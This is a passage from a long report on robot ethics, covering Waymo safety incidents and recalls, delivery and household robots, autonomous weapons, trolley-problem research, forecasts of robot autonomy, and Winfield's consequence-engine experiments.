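Another incident followed in late May, when a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading for a burning block of flats, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In July NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote publicly to companies developing driverless vehicles. Extracts from his letter in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describe a "clear pattern"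 of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, traffic cones and flashing lights.

Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergencies are rare "edge cases". He promised to meet with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter named no company, and the agency hadn't yet opened a formal investigation. Human drivers who obstruct an emergency crew can face fines or jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for the same thing.

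Waymo's cars could also rank hazards wrongly at motorway roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, says that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The workers in the zone bear most of that risk, though passengers share it. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car sped up past construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

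The fix didn't prevent further incidents. In November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall filing listed 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. By the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

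A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. When something then briefly hid the officer from view, the car failed to stay stopped, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Someone had to build into the car what a human driver already knows, that an order to stop still applies when, for example, a lorry passes in front of the officer.

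The freeway ban is close to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's recommendation to restrict where people use unpredictable robots. This suits freeways because an operator can exclude them from its cars' routes. The operator could also keep cars away from schools for an hour twice a day, though that would be less convenient. Ambulances are harder to avoid because they can come down any street at any time, so a robotaxi that works in a city has to be able to make way for them.

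### Pavements, warehouses and homes

Pavement delivery robots make ethical decisions, though people rarely think of them that way. Two large operators, Starship Technologies and Serve Robotics, each had around 2,000 robots or more by the end of 2025. The robots steer around pedestrians and choose when to cross a road, with remote staff available to help. They are slower and lighter than cars, but pedestrians bear nearly all the risk, and people with disabilities probably bear more than their share.

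In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a busy road while a Starship robot waited on the dropped kerb she needed to get back onto the pavement. The robot had stopped as a precaution against traffic, but this left her in the road. The university suspended the trial while the company investigated. Stopping often seems the safe choice when a robot's software can't determine what to do, but a stationary robot can still block someone who urgently needs to pass, such as a wheelchair user or an ambulance crew.

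Humanoid robots have made fewer such decisions so far, partly because their makers have kept them in controlled places. Agility Robotics' Digit began commercial work in a warehouse in the US state of Georgia in 2024, moving plastic crates in an area separated from human workers. The separation protects the workers without requiring the robot to make judgments about them.

A home is harder to control. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid priced at $20,000. When Neo can't do a chore, the owner can let a company employee operate it remotely, looking through its cameras. The robot then has less to decide, but a stranger can see into the house. The owner can consent to that, but a visiting friend or a child may not know that anyone is watching. Protecting them is at present mostly a matter of robot ethics, because it depends on rules the company sets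 for its staff.

Care robots in ordinary use are also simpler than the research prototypes. Paro, a robotic seal from Japan, responds to touch and sound and has comforted people with dementia since the 2000s. It doesn't decide whether to report a missed pill. It still poses some risk, since a person with dementia may believe it is alive, but a nurse or relative decides whether to hand it over. Hardly any care robots on the market weigh a patient's health against the patient's wishes, as Anderson and Anderson programmed Nao to do. There is no reliable worldwide count of care robots, partly because the term covers everything from toy animals to machines that lift patients.

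### Weapons and the UN talks

Some weapons already select and fire on targets without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun defends ships against incoming missiles, which a person would be too slow to shoot down, and the crew decides when to switch it into automatic mode. Governments don't publish a total for such systems, and any total would depend on how much autonomy a weapon needs to be counted. These weapons endanger anyone they could misidentify as a target, including civilians and soldiers trying to surrender.

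No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The ordinary laws of war apply to them, so an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, affirmed this in guiding principles in 2019. They also agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because a machine can't be held to account. A US Defense Department directive, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every target.

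States disagree about whether to go further. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations, with Russia among the three. But the vote didn't oblige any country to change its weapons, and the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one state can hold them up.

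The Geneva experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. Even a successful conference couldn't have changed the law by the end of the year, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have consented to it, and binds only the states that consent. Without the moratorium that Arkin supported, each government largely judges for itself whether its weapons meet the laws of war.

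### The dilemma that people expected

For much of the 2010s, public discussion of robot ethics centred on a driverless car that has to choose whom to kill. The idea comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workers, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may turn. Judith Jarvis Thomson added a version in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the tram's path. Most people think this would be wrong, although it too would kill one person to save five. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to test whether it matters how a death comes about, for example as a side effect or as a means of saving others.

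Awad, Dsouza and colleagues studied the problem with an online survey, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Respondents chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers varied the size of each group, the people's age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China.

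The survey is good evidence of what its visitors preferred, but it doesn't establish what a car should do. The visitors were volunteers and mostly young men. They knew for certain who would die, and they knew things that a real car can't reliably detect, such as who was a doctor.

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected one of the preferences in 2017. The ninth of its 20 rules forbids programming a car to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. The rule also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission added that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. It accepted that no rule for true dilemmas could be beyond ethical dispute.

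Winfield and colleagues wanted to leave choices about which of two groups a car should kill out of design altogether, and the Waymo incidents mostly support them. NHTSA and people in Austin asked why a car didn't wait for children, make way for an ambulance or keep out of a lane where people were working. Nobody asked whom it should kill. Each case had a right answer that most drivers know.

The incidents fit less well with the idea that a robot only needs to avoid crashing. Two of Waymo's recall filings describe software that gave one consideration too much weight relative to another. These conflicts were less dramatic than the trolley problem but far more common. The cars had to resolve them while driving, and nobody had described the options in advance.

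### Between a lorry and a cyclist

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, defended the trolley problem in a different form in *The trolley, the bull bar, and why engineers should care* (2019). They accepted that a car may never face a clear choice between two victims. But ordinary driving choices, such as how much room to leave on each side, change how likely different people are to get hurt. Across a fleet, these small changes add up to injuries, and engineers influence who suffers them even if they never think about it.

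The paper uses the bull bar as a comparison. This metal frame on the front of a car protects the vehicle but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one are not choosing to hurt anyone in particular, but statistics can reveal the added harm, and European regulators acted on it.

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis passes between a lorry on the left and a cyclist on the right ten million times a year. Moving left gives the cyclist more room but puts the passengers closer to the lorry. Suppose also that each 25 centimetres towards the lorry halves the number of cyclists seriously injured and doubles the number of passengers seriously injured. The figures below are invented.

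| Position of the car | Cyclists injured per year | Passengers injured per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 cm towards the lorry | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 cm towards the lorry | 2 | 8 | 10 |

An engineer who wants the fewest injuries will move the car 25 centimetres to the left. That spares four cyclists a year and injures two more passengers, and nobody can know in advance who they will be. The first and last rows have the same total, but cyclists suffer most of the injuries in the first and passengers in the last. Someone might still defend the last row because the passengers chose the ride and gain from it, while cyclists get no benefit.

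A company may be tempted to choose the policy in the first row, because passengers are its customers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), an earlier study by the same three researchers, found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. The German rule seems to favour the middle row, because that policy is general programming that reduces injuries, though the rule's ban on offsetting victims against one another makes this less certain. Watching one car pass one cyclist would not reveal which policy a company had chosen, so a regulator would need the design documents or records from the whole fleet.

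The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. This would probably be safer for both, but it would delay the passengers and the traffic behind by a few seconds. Much of the ethics of ordinary driving is about how much delay some people should accept to reduce the danger to others. It rarely looks like a dilemma because the delay is so short.

On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers how well the car reacted once it had seen the child, but not how fast it should have been going beforehand.

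The car's speed before it braked seems to have mattered too, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had been travelling at a little under 16 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Driving slightly slower past every school at drop-off time would delay each passenger by a few seconds and benefit children who run between parked cars. There was some warning, since NHTSA (2026) recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at those hours, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

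## How reliable are forecasts of robot autonomy?

Robotaxis already have to balance one road user's interests against another's, but most robots that could look after people at home are still prototypes. Anyone deciding when to start work on assuring these home robots needs an estimate of when they will arrive and of how wrong such estimates usually are. Most past forecasts of robot autonomy were too early, often by five years or more, but one well-known sceptic expected robotaxis about eight years later than they arrived.

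### Forecasts that have come due

Wendell Wallach, who co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics?*, reportedly predicted in 2007 that an autonomous computer system would cause a disaster within a few years. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a disaster. On 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9% in a leading US share index, much of which reversed within half an hour. If that counts, his timing was good. If a disaster has to kill people, he was about eight years too early. The clearest fatal case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

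For *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), the Pew Research Center asked internet experts about a scenario for 2020 in which automation had removed people so far from surveillance, security and tracking that nobody could reverse the resulting dangers. Engineers and computer scientists tended to disagree with the scenario, while many sociologists and government workers took it more seriously. Alejandro Pisanty of the Internet Society joked that designers had better put hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes. Twelve years later, an automated flight-control system contributed to the first 737 MAX crash. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it is "always around 20 years away, whatever the year". The report also included a bolder forecast by Ian Pearson, British Telecom's futurologist, who expected fully conscious robots with superhuman intelligence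 by 2020.

The Pentagon's expectation is easier to check than Wallach's. An interview with Arkin from October 2007, now on HistoryNet, opens with the claim that a third of the Pentagon's deep-strike aircraft and ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. The figure comes from a defence law of 2000, in which Congress set a goal of 2010 for the aircraft and 2015 for the vehicles. This was closer to an instruction than a forecast, and the armed forces met neither date. In 2009 the army cancelled Future Combat Systems, which was supposed to supply many of the vehicles. The law also counted remote-controlled machines as unmanned, so even meeting both goals would have shown little about autonomy.

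Carmakers' forecasts were no more accurate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, tracks 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had fallen due and none of those had come true.

Three well-known promises about driverless cars show how large the errors can be. General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise only began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise suspended operations the next year, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and General Motors closed Cruise in 2024. Ford promised to have large numbers of driverless cars carrying passengers in 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the venture that was developing the technology. In April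 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's service started in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

These companies were trying to attract buyers and investors, and Brooks compiled his list to make a point about hype, so the list probably makes forecasting look worse than it is. It is still a fair reason to be cautious about a company's own launch dates.

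### A sceptic's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well, and that when he was wrong, he had usually been a little too optimistic.

In August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Rodney Brooks declared several of his predictions correct ahead of time. One was that no robotaxi service would cover 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have had to grow from ten to 50 in 2027. Another was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He had not yet seen a robot that could do even one such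 task reliably. He also hadn't seen a plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door.

Brooks's good score is partly due to the form of his predictions. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so a forecaster who gave "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a nearly perfect record. Brooks's largest error was a date that proved too late. He predicted that no robotaxi service would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in part of one city, before 2032. By the start of 2025 he had conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like such a service.

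He only half conceded, because he had meant cars that need no help, and people at Waymo still help the cars remotely. That distinction is reasonable for engineering but makes little difference for assurance. The car decides when to brake without anyone's approval, so a child in front of it is in the same danger whether or not an assistant in Michigan can advise it remotely.

| Forecast | Date forecast | What happened | Error |
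|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous computer system causes a disaster (Wallach) | Within a few years of 2007 | 2010, or 2018 if people must die | None, or about 8 years too early |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned (Congress) | 2015 | Not by late 2026 | At least 11 years too early |
| Robotaxi service (General Motors) | 2019 | 2022 | 3 years too early |
| Over a million robotaxis (Tesla) | 2020 | Not by late 2026 | At least 6 years too early |
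| Driverless cars in volume for ride-hailing (Ford) | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 | At least 5 years too early |
| Robotaxis with free choice of stops in one US city (Brooks) | No earlier than 2032 | 2024, with remote help | About 8 years too late |

Brooks also predicted that no car would use a built-in answer to the trolley problem in an accident before 2050, and nothing so far suggests he was wrong.

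### What forecasters expect now

The best current forecasts come from a panel called LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set it up to replace bold claims with predictions that can turn out false (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel sends new questions every month to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. It also surveys superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public.

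Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expected this share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. The expert median for 2027 was 7.3%. A superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expected only 2.2% in 2027 but 17.3% in 2030.

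The superforecaster's numbers fit a share doubling every year. The expert medians imply that it doubles about every eight months until the end of 2027 and about every two years after that. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of three for 2027 but nearly agree for 2030. Some experts may have counted announced launches and then run out of announcements. In any case, the date of need for robotaxis has already passed, so these forecasts are about how many people an unsolved problem will affect.

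Another survey, McKinsey's *Where to next?*, asked specialists in autonomous vehicles when various uses would become common. Their dates were one to two years later, on average, than in 2023, and they now expected a large-scale global rollout of robotaxis in 2030. LEAP's forecasts for AI as a whole have moved the other way. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

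For household robots, there are fewer forecasts and their wording is looser. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* asks whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, its 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. The question is mostly about price, not whether a robot could work as a household servant. A robot that learned to fold towels from a video but needed a remote operator for everything else might qualify. The Neo humanoid, priced at exactly $20,000, would not qualify however capable it was, because the price must be below that.

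On a panel in March 2026, two Chinese industry figures gave very different estimates of how long humanoid robots would take to reach a "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough to mass adoption. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Daxiao Robotics, thought it could take as little as two years, while Shao Hao of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab thought it could take closer to ten. Both work for companies that hope to sell such robots. CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* also reports that the panel as a whole expected gradual progress, industry by industry, with no single breakthrough.

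An earlier panel, surveyed in 2020 and 2021, estimated that machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes within ten years, by 2030 or 2031. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reasonably asks what automating 47% of dishwashing would mean. A robot that loads the dishwasher but leaves the pans might qualify, as might one that does everything in half of all homes. The post also objects that LEAP's baseline scenario for AI progress assumes contested points, so even a panel's "slow" scenario can contain forecasts that are open to dispute.

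Hardly anyone has forecast when robots will do general physical work by putting a precise question to a large sample. Existing estimates differ widely. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid company who expected such robots in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invented new mechanical systems. He has built humanoids since 1992, but he also runs a company whose warehouse robots compete with them.

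The research group Epoch AI looked at what robots can do now instead of predicting a date. It found that robots are used commercially for fairly simple tasks, such as warehouse picking and delivery, which purpose-built systems already handle well. Robots weren't yet reliable enough at harder tasks for widespread commercial use, whichever method their makers used.

### Extending a trend

Some people predict when robots will become autonomous by measuring how fast machines are improving and extrapolating the trend. The result depends heavily on which machines they measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon for software tasks was doubling about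 every four months. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used a different method, based on how long the car drives between failures, and found a doubling time of about 20 months.

Over five years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by about 33,000. Doubling every 20 months multiplies it by eight.

Tesla's progress is an imperfect proxy for progress in self-driving as a whole. When METR measured it, Waymo was already running cars with nobody at the wheel, but METR's graph didn't include Waymo, the best system. METR also warns that each result is noisy. The evidence for robot arms is even thinner. METR listed detailed results from RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, among the data it still wanted.

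A robot that succeeds half the time is also no use for most physical work. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model that makes it possible to convert one level of reliability into another. Suppose the chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*H*)

A robot with a horizon of one hour completes a one-hour chore half the time and a two-hour chore a quarter of the time. It completes a chore 99.9% of the time if the chore takes about five seconds, which is 1/693 of its horizon.

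To do an hour's work with 99.9% reliability, the robot would need a horizon 693 times longer, or between nine and ten doublings. That would take about three years at the pace of software and nearly 16 at Tesla's pace. The starting point of one hour is invented, and real robots don't fail at a constant rate, but the calculation suggests why two engineers looking at the same prototype can disagree about whether to work on the ethics of care robots this year or in a decade or two. How much reliability is enough also depends on the chore. A robot that lifts patients needs to be more reliable than one that carries towels, because a dropped patient may die.

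### Why dates slip

Forecasts of robot autonomy are most often too early because the last few situations take longer to handle than all the rest. On 20 December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. That had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, requests came in faster than people could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when many cars met the same rare situation at once.

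Brooks had seen a smaller example outside his house that November. A delivery driver was lowering a nine-foot load from a truck on a steep street, and an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk at the car three times to make it back away. He thought a human driver would have understood what was going on and turned round. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a car can perform well in traffic and still fail to recognise a situation that a stranger would understand immediately.

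Hardware causes other delays. Factory and warehouse robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Many makers now build lighter humanoids, which do less damage when they fall, but a light robot can't hold up an old person who loses their balance. Elder care, the job people most often cite as a reason for building humanoids, is therefore one of the hardest to make safe. Brooks also reports that humanoids' batteries last minutes, not hours.

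Robots also lack training data. A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while buttoning a shirt. Shao said he expected a ten-year wait because such data is hard to collect cheaply. Epoch AI found that even robots built on general-purpose models need extra training on the specific task to reach their best performance on harder tasks.

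Cost and regulation can prevent the deployment of a robot that works. Each remote assistant and repair worker adds to the price of a driverless ride, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the companies make a profit. A bad accident can close a service, as it did for Cruise. The superforecaster pointed out that a year without growth after a regulatory backlash would change the forecast dramatically. If the share of trips otherwise doubles every year, one lost year cuts the 2030 figure from 17% to under 9%.

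Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, it would take time to make enough of them for widespread use in homes. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly factories could supply robots that can do most manual work if demand were almost unlimited. Companies can copy software in seconds, but they need buildings, motors and gearboxes to make robots.

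### Why dates jump

Forecasters who relied on these obstacles have also underestimated how fast robots would improve. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months.

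Holson's tasks are much closer to housework than the dancing that robot makers often film. But completing one for a video is much easier than doing it every day in a stranger's kitchen, and Brooks was still complaining in August 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any real home.

Computer vision is an older precedent. For decades researchers cited it as something people find easy and computers find hard. In 2012 and 2013 computers became much better at recognising objects, because researchers had begun to use graphics chips for deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning had existed since the 1980s. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses this history to argue that "robotics is hard"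 is false comfort. Nobody can rule out a breakthrough in robotics tomorrow, any more than Hans Moravec could have ruled one out in vision when he wrote about the difficulty of perception in 1988.

Experts may also be underestimating progress in AI software. In spring 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. LEAP asked experts what task length the best model would manage at that reliability by the end of the year, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

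This progress could reach robots in two ways. General-purpose models can take over part of the robot's job, such as working out what an instruction means or where an object belongs. AI could also speed up the research itself, though this is less certain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the automation of AI research seriously, but when they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Robotics research is also limited by the time physical tests take. Even if an AI system designs a better gripper in an hour, it still has to wait while the gripper picks up ten thousand cups.

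### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues think that arguments about capability leave out the main constraint. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and also the view that existing professions and rules are fixed and technology should fit around them. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials limit how fast new drugs reach patients, but ask how to make the trials faster.

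There is some historical evidence that new technologies spread slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo was testing cars on public roads more than 15 years before most politicians took an interest. In his piece on Moravec, Narayanan concludes that if new abilities take a long time to spread, nobody has to predict breakthroughs, because there will be time to react after they happen. He adds that people usually waste that time.

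This is a good guide to when robots will be common, but a less reliable one to when they will need ethical assurance. That need begins when dangerous robots first enter use, which may be decades before robots are common. For example, Waymo's cars were driving past school buses when autonomous vehicles still provided a tiny share of American journeys.

Physical robots spread slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, but new behaviour can spread through an existing fleet as fast as any other software update, and much faster than organisations can adapt. The school bus fault arrived in a software release. A company with a million household robots could change how all of them handle refusals in one night, while the hospitals, families and inspectors around them would still be relying on instructions for the old behaviour.

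Citing slow adoption as a reason to put off gathering safety evidence can also be circular. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives safety as one reason why AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. If so, adoption is slow partly because regulators and buyers insist on evidence, and the argument relies on other people not putting off that work.

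Some bottlenecks serve a purpose. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo impedes progress, since they consider the cars safer than human drivers. But a car that is safer on average can still drive into a closed lane where people are working. California's freeway ban slowed the technology down because of a problem that its engineers could fix.

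### Human-level AI and full ethical agents

The longest forecast in this debate concerns full ethical agents, the most demanding kind of machine. Winfield and colleagues held that these would need human-level AI. Winfield had told Create, an Australian engineering magazine, that human-level AI was "hundreds of years" off, if it ever came. If both claims are right, nobody alive today needs to plan for such a robot.

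The second claim now looks much too confident. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

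Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts could be as wrong as the carmakers were. They also gave a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, so Winfield may still be right. But planners can no longer safely assume that it is hundreds of years away.

Rapid progress on software tasks makes the shorter dates more plausible, but it is weaker evidence about moral judgement. An AI can learn programming from millions of attempts because a computer can test whether each one works. Nobody has a program that checks whether a robot was right to accept a patient's refusal. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and most moral questions are open-ended.

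The first claim, that full ethical agents need human-level AI, still holds, but human-level AI is only a minimum requirement. Moor also required consciousness, free will and intentionality. LEAP's definition includes none of these, and a machine could outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant without being conscious. An estimate of 2050 for artificial general intelligence therefore isn't an estimate for full ethical agents. Pearson's date of 2020 for conscious robots is a reason not to estimate when full ethical agents will arrive, since researchers still don't agree on how they would recognise a conscious machine.

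The claim may be too strong if we drop Moor's requirements about the mind. A robot that only has to make a sensible moral judgement and explain it to a patient doesn't need to outperform professionals in every occupation. Some of what people hoped for from a full ethical agent could then arrive well before human-level AI, even if we still don't know whether the machine is conscious.

Neither claim was a reason to delay work on explicit ethical agents. Winfield argued that his laboratory robots already qualified as explicit ethical agents, and they used a rule only a few lines long to choose the action that left a person least unsafe. A care robot that weighs a patient's refusal of a pill against the patient's health needs more than that, but it doesn't need to match a human at everything. It could reach the market long before human-level AI, or some years after if developing a robot hand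 that can open a pill bottle takes longer.

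## How have ethical robots been built and tested?

Winfield's laboratory robots have ethics simple enough to work through by hand. Other researchers have built more elaborate machines. Wallach and Allen sorted such machines by where their ethics comes from. In a top-down machine, people choose the ethical rules and program them in. Charisi and colleagues explain that a bottom-up machine uses a program that learns right from wrong without following any one ethical theory. Winfield's papers use the two labels the other way round.

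Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They counted software as well as robots, and included designs that nobody had built if the paper gave enough detail. In one of the five laboratory demonstrations that Winfield and colleagues counted, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to hit back when attacked. In another, a robot could refuse an instruction that would harm it.

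The best-documented systems choose sensibly between a few options. But people supplied most of the facts the machines needed to choose, which limits what the experiments can show about a robot in someone's home.

### Simulating the next ten seconds

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what would follow from each action the robot could take next. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Every half second it goes through these steps:

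1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. It simulates one possible action for ten seconds, including what the others would do in that time.
3. It scores the danger to each party, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It does the same for the remaining actions, about 30 in all.
5. It applies an ethical rule to the scores and, if necessary, changes the controller's choice.

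The number of actions the simulator can test depends on computing power. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have left time for only 15. A modern computer could test far more, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle.

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe. Winfield, Blum and Liu illustrate this with a robot that has four options as a human walks towards a hole.

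| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

The human's scores differ, so the second part of the rule applies. The lowest is 4, so the robot moves ahead and to the right. It accepts a collision that it could have avoided by standing still. If the human were walking safely away from the hole, all four scores in that column would be 0, and the robot would choose the safest action for itself.

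A programmer could instead add the two scores in each row and pick the lowest total. Here that gives the same answer, because the collision totals 8 and the next best options total 10. But if a collision scored 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised totals would stand still while the human fell. The two-part rule would still send it to rescue the human. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the real robots used weighted sums, with weights that put the human's safety first. Anyone checking such a robot would therefore have to check the weights, because they determine much of its ethical behaviour.

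### One human in danger, then two

In the experiments, the ethical robot, called A, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a square hole in the way that existed only in software. Other small robots stood in for humans. They could steer around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

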